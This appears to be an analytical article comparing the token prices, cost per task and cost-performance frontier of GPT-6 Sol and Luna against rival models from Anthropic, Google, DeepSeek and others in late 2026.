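MiMo is a small fraction of a cent cheaper for the sample request because the request has five input tokens per output token, just below the break-even point.

Reasoning can change which model is cheaper, because it adds output tokens. Suppose a firm summarises a million 6,000-token documents in 500 tokens each. Without reasoning, there are 12 input tokens per output token, and the job costs $850 on Luna and $980 on MiMo. If each model also generates 1,000 reasoning tokens per document, the ratio falls to four, and the job costs $1,350 on Luna and $1,260 on MiMo.

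The break-even point also depends on the tokenizers. It would fall from 5.5 to about 3.6 if MiMo's tokenizer produced 10% more tokens than OpenAI's for both input and output, and rise to about 9.5 if it produced 10% fewer. A customer whose jobs fall within that range can't tell from the price lists which model is cheaper.

Adding input and output prices ranks two models reliably when one is at least as cheap on both rates, because that model costs no more for any mix of uncached tokens. This is true of Grok 4.7 against GPT-6 Sol on short prompts. The sum can mislead when each model is cheaper on one rate. In January, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash at $1.50/$7.50 will have a higher total than Grok 4.7 at $2/$6, but it will cost less on any job with more than three input tokens per output token.

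### Rival prices by December 2026

The table lists the main models that rivals released after the launch. Anthropic's prices come from its November price page, and the other companies' prices come from Willison's notes.

| Model | Released | Price | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | $2/$10 | same price at any prompt length |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | $2/$10 | |
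| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | autumn | $4/$20 | $2/$10 until 30 November |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | $1.50/$7.50 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.50/$2.50 above 100,000 prompt tokens |
| Muse Ember | November | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.30/$1.50 above 200,000 prompt tokens |

Opus 5.5 still cost $4/$20 in mid-November. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon are scheduled to cost the same from 1 December, including $0.20 for cached input. Moonshot charged $3/$15 for Kimi K3 in July and $2/$10 for K3.1 Pro, the same cut Anthropic made from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

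Anthropic cut its Haiku price by 90% in one release, which removed Luna's tenfold price advantage on short prompts. On longer prompts, the three small models that share a headline price can cost very different amounts. The next table shows the cost of uncached input only, assuming each company applies its higher rate to the whole prompt and counts the same number of tokens.

| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
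|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 150,000 | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 250,000 | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 300,000 | 6 cents | 9 cents | 15 cents |

Anthropic counts cached text towards Haiku's 100,000-token limit, so an agent with a long history costs five times as much per token for every step beyond it. If Haiku 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as Opus 5.5, a coding prompt of about 67,000 Luna tokens would reach that limit. Muse Ember has the cheapest cached input of the three on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, at $0.004 per million tokens compared with $0.01 for Luna and for Haiku below its limit.

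## Cost per task compared with rival models

GPT-6 Sol cost less per task than its strongest new rival, Claude Opus 5.5, but the difference was smaller than their token prices suggest. On launch day, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $1.06 for Sol at max effort and $1.34 for Opus 5.5 at its default setting. Sol's input and output rates were half those of Opus 5.5, but its tasks cost only 21% less, and it scored 3.7 points lower. OpenAI reported savings of 60% to 91% in its own comparisons, which used older Claude models.

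### OpenAI's launch comparisons

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* lists four benchmarks on which OpenAI gave a figure for the saving: AutomationBench, which covers business workflows across 47 software tools; DeepSWE, which consists of programming tasks; OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer; and Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark for agents.

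| Benchmark | GPT-6 Sol | Claude model | Sol's cost per task as a share of Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | higher score, at xhigh effort | Opus 5, at max effort | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 56.4%, at max | Opus 5, lower even at its best | 40% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8%, at max | Fable 5, 69.9% at its best | about 20% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline) | 60.5%, at xhigh | Opus 5, 60.3% at medium | about 20% |

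Dividing the cost ratio by the price ratio gives relative token use, as in the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 cost $5/$25, and GPT-6 Sol's rates for input, output, cached input and cache writes were all exactly 40% of Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 cost $10/$50. If Fable 5 cost the same and its cached input cost $1, GPT-6 Sol's rates were all 20% of Fable 5's.

| Benchmark | Cost ratio | Price ratio | Sol's token use relative to Claude's |
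|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

On Agents' Last Exam and DeepSWE, Sol cost less than the Claude models only because its price per token was lower, as it used no fewer tokens than they did. On the other two benchmarks, it also used far fewer tokens, and on AutomationBench this saved more than the lower price did.

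### Older rivals and uneven effort settings

Digital Matters objected that OpenAI had reported all these figures itself and had compared Sol with Opus 5, although Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about 90 minutes earlier. The comparison was already out of date for anyone choosing a model that afternoon, though OpenAI could hardly have rerun its tests in that time.

Anthropic claims that typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Most of that saving comes from lower prices. Anthropic cut the price of input, output and cache writes by 20% and of cached input by 60%. These cuts reduce the cost of the earlier 40-step agent run by 33%, from $3.13 to $2.10. Opus 5.5 would also need to use about 11% fewer tokens to bring the saving to 40%.

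If the 40% reduction in the rival's cost held on OpenAI's benchmarks, Sol's cost as a share of the rival's would rise from 9% to 15% on AutomationBench, from 40% to 67% on Agents' Last Exam, and from 20% to 33% on OSWorld. Sol would still be cheaper on all three, but its saving on Agents' Last Exam would shrink from 60% to 33%. Opus 5.5 might also score higher than Sol.

The DeepSWE comparison has a similar problem because it uses Fable 5, which Anthropic had already replaced with Fable 5.1. Cached input costs 75% less with Fable 5.1, which would lower Fable's cost on the 40-step run from $6.25 to $4.75. Sol would then cost 26% as much as Fable instead of 20%. OpenAI did use Fable 5.1, at xhigh effort, for its FrontierCode claim.

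OpenAI's choice of effort settings probably had a larger effect. On AutomationBench, it compared Sol at xhigh with Opus 5 at max, which is typically a model's most expensive setting. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 cost about 4.5 times as much per task at max as at its default. If the same ratio held for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, Sol would have cost about 40% as much as Opus 5 at its default, compared with 9% at max. Artificial Analysis found in its launch-day tests of business workflows that Sol matched Opus 5.5 at 40% of the cost. The agreement is partly luck because the two figures concern different Claude models, but 40% is a safer figure for planning than 9%.

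The OSWorld comparison is fairer because it compares the models' costs at nearly the same score. It doesn't establish which model is better at using a computer. OpenAI cited the Claude model's highest score on Agents' Last Exam and DeepSWE but its medium-effort score on OSWorld, so Opus 5 may well have scored above 60.3% at a higher setting.

A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and this time compared the model mainly with its own flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It said the new model nearly matched Astra on agentic coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. This claim is easier to check because Artificial Analysis had tested both models on the same index.

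### Sol and Opus 5.5 in independent tests

At equal token counts, the 40-step run costs 60% as much on GPT-6 Sol as on Opus 5.5. In Artificial Analysis' launch-day test, Sol cost 79% as much as Opus 5.5. If the test's tasks have a mix of tokens similar to the run's, Sol used about a third more tokens than Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic's tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens. At least part of this difference is due to the settings, because Sol ran at its highest effort and Opus 5.5 did not.

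Sol's weakest result was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it completed 43.9% of the command-line jobs, compared with 52.5% for Opus 5.5. A customer who retries each job until it succeeds would need an average of 2.28 attempts with Sol and 1.90 with Opus 5.5, so Sol saves money only if each attempt costs less than 84% as much as one with Opus. At the index-wide ratio of 79%, Sol would be about 5% cheaper per completed job.

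Even that small advantage is doubtful. The calculation gives every retry the same chance of success as the first attempt, but a model that fails a hard job once is likely to fail it again. Checking for failures could also cost more than Sol saves, since the 28-cent difference in average cost per index task pays for about 17 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

Popular AI (2026) made a similar distinction in *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, based on early coding tests. It recommended Sol for routine features, repetitive edits and writing tests, and said Opus 5.5 might be worth its higher price for ambiguous bugs, changes across a whole codebase and long unsupervised jobs. That seems right for September, but GPT-6.1 Sol then gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, reaching about 56%, above Opus 5.5's launch-day result.

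At max effort, Opus 5.5 scores about seven points higher than at its default setting and costs $4.64 more per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a score of 58 at $5.98 per task, which is about ten points above GPT-6 Sol for 5.6 times the cost.

The extra spending doesn't always produce an answer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, twice asked Opus 5.5 at max for his usual drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Both times, the model reasoned until it reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens and returned nothing. Each attempt took nearly 20 minutes and cost $2.56. GPT-6 Sol has the same output limit, so a similar failure would cost $1.28.

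Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the index at the max setting, which Willison suspected was "effectively useless". Two runs of one whimsical prompt can't establish that, but they do show why a customer should cap the output on simple jobs with any model.

### The cost-performance frontier

A model is on the cost-performance frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier, if no other model both scores higher and costs less. A model off the frontier is a poor choice on these two measures. The best choice among the models on it depends on how much a higher score is worth to the customer.

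Each effort setting counts as a separate point, so a model can be on the frontier at some settings but not others. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra was off the frontier at every setting, because a Sol or Luna setting always scored higher at no extra cost, or as high for less.

The next table applies the test to six results from September.

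| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Models here that beat it on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $5.98 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53 | $3.26 | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 52 | $0.72 | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 51.2 | $1.34 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 47.5 | $1.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 at default |

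On launch day, GPT-6 Sol at max cost 28 cents less per task than Opus 5.5 at its default effort setting, but scored 3.7 points lower. Opus 5.5 at a lower effort setting, or another company's model, could still have beaten Sol on both cost and score.

A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than both at a lower cost. Artificial Analysis found that every effort level of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the frontier, meaning that no cheaper model was as intelligent. So GPT-6 Sol at max could have been on the frontier for at most seven days.

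### Equal token prices and unequal task costs

GPT-6 Sol had the same token price as Claude Sonnet 5 but scored about ten points higher on the Intelligence Index, where Sonnet 5 scored 38 at max effort.

The difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was larger still. Sonnet 5 completed 10.3% of the jobs in Anthropic's test, compared with Sol's 43.9% in Artificial Analysis' test. Since the two models have the same rates, Sonnet 5 would have to use less than a quarter as many tokens per attempt to match Sol's cost per completed job, which is unlikely given how many tokens its tokenizer produces. Differences between the two test set-ups could change these percentages, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result, so Sol was almost certainly the cheaper model for technical work of this kind.

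That comparison became outdated six days later, when Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 at the same token price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' finding that the model scored 18 points higher than Sonnet 5 at max effort and came within two points of Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 also used more output tokens per task than any other model the firm had measured.

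By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, the new model typically needed far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same work and cost up to 30% less per task. Both findings can be true. Artificial Analysis measured the model at max effort, where it can keep reasoning for a long time on hard problems, while Anthropic compared both models on the same work and reported its largest saving.

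Sonnet 5.5's record token use is an average at max effort, so it doesn't support 24/7 Wall St.'s conclusion that every call uses more tokens than any earlier result. A short summary at low effort could easily use fewer tokens than before.

At max effort, Sonnet 5.5 probably costs more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. It must generate more output tokens per task than Opus 5.5, which cost $5.98 per task. If output made up 29% of that cost, as it did on GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5.5 generated about 87,000 output tokens per task. At Sonnet's rate of $10 per million, that many tokens would cost $0.87, which is more than GPT-6.1 Sol's entire cost of $0.72, even before adding the cost of Sonnet's input. The conclusion fails only if output made up less than 24% of Opus 5.5's cost, which seems unlikely because output accounted for about 60% of the $8,708 that Artificial Analysis spent running the whole index on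 Opus 5.5.

Sonnet 5.5 used more tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol but also scored four points higher. Customers who need that score may find it good value, especially as Opus 5.5 at max scores only two points higher than Sonnet 5.5 and its output costs twice as much.

Other models priced at $2/$10 also differed widely in ability. In late October, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, Gemini 4 Argon (then at its launch price) at 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 on a new version of the index.

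### Luna and the cheapest rivals

The best available comparison for Luna uses results from the summer, when DeepSeek's cheap model was slightly less capable than OpenAI's. Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart in which the 31 July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at max effort for roughly 2.8 cents per task. Similarly capable models, such as MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3 at low effort, cost about ten times as much.

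That was about a third less than the estimated 4.2 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna after its July price cut, though the rival model scored one point lower. At GPT-6 Luna's rates, the estimate for Luna falls to 2 cents, nearly 30% less than the rival's cost. GPT-6 Luna would remain cheaper than the rival unless it used over 40% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Luna.

This estimate is of little use for comparing the models sold since then. DeepSeek had moved to V4.1 Flash by the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna. V4.1 Flash has different peak and off-peak prices, so a 30% cost advantage for either model could disappear or reverse depending on when a customer runs the job.

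Luna and DeepSeek's model may also differ more in ability than they once did. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell sharply on the harder September index, while in October Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, as the leading models that anyone could download. If DeepSeek's model now completes more tasks, Luna could cost less per attempt but more per completed task. On easy jobs such as extracting names and dates, both models probably succeed nearly every time, so whichever costs less per attempt also costs less per completed task.

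Equal token prices also led to different task costs among Luna's newer American rivals. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same headline price as Luna, and both scored 36 on the index in November. Artificial Analysis found that Ember cost a third as much per task as Haiku at max effort.

Cheaper caching explains some of that gap. At equal token counts, Ember costs about 4.8 cents on the 40-step run, 23% less than Haiku's 6.25 cents. Haiku's higher rates for long prompts probably explain more of it, and Haiku may also have used more tokens.

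Luna keeps its ordinary rates for much longer prompts than Haiku does, so long tasks should cost less on Luna if token use is similar. But Artificial Analysis called Ember the cheapest model scoring 36, so any Luna setting with that score must cost more per task. Luna could still be on the cost-performance frontier at a setting that scores higher than Ember, or at a low setting that costs less.

### The standing in November 2026

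GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score in November at about 15% of the cost per task, and nearly all of that saving comes from its lower prices. OpenAI charges a fifth of Astra's rates for GPT-6.2 Sol's input and output, and a tenth for its cached input. The 40-step run costs $1.05 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $6.25 with Astra, a ratio of 17%. Using about a tenth fewer tokens would bring GPT-6.2 Sol's ratio down to 15%.

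At launch, GPT-6 Sol was about ten points behind Opus 5.5 at max effort. Eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol was two points behind, scoring 57 to Opus 5.5's 59. If the cost ratio between Opus 5.5 and Astra has not changed since September, GPT-6.2 Sol reached that score for about 8% of Opus 5.5's cost at max effort. This is a rough estimate because the index changed in October.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, and both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

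Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, and that only Anthropic and Meta also had models on it. Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had none, although several of their models have lower token prices than Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol was also on the separate frontier for coding agents at several effort levels, despite its lower coding score.
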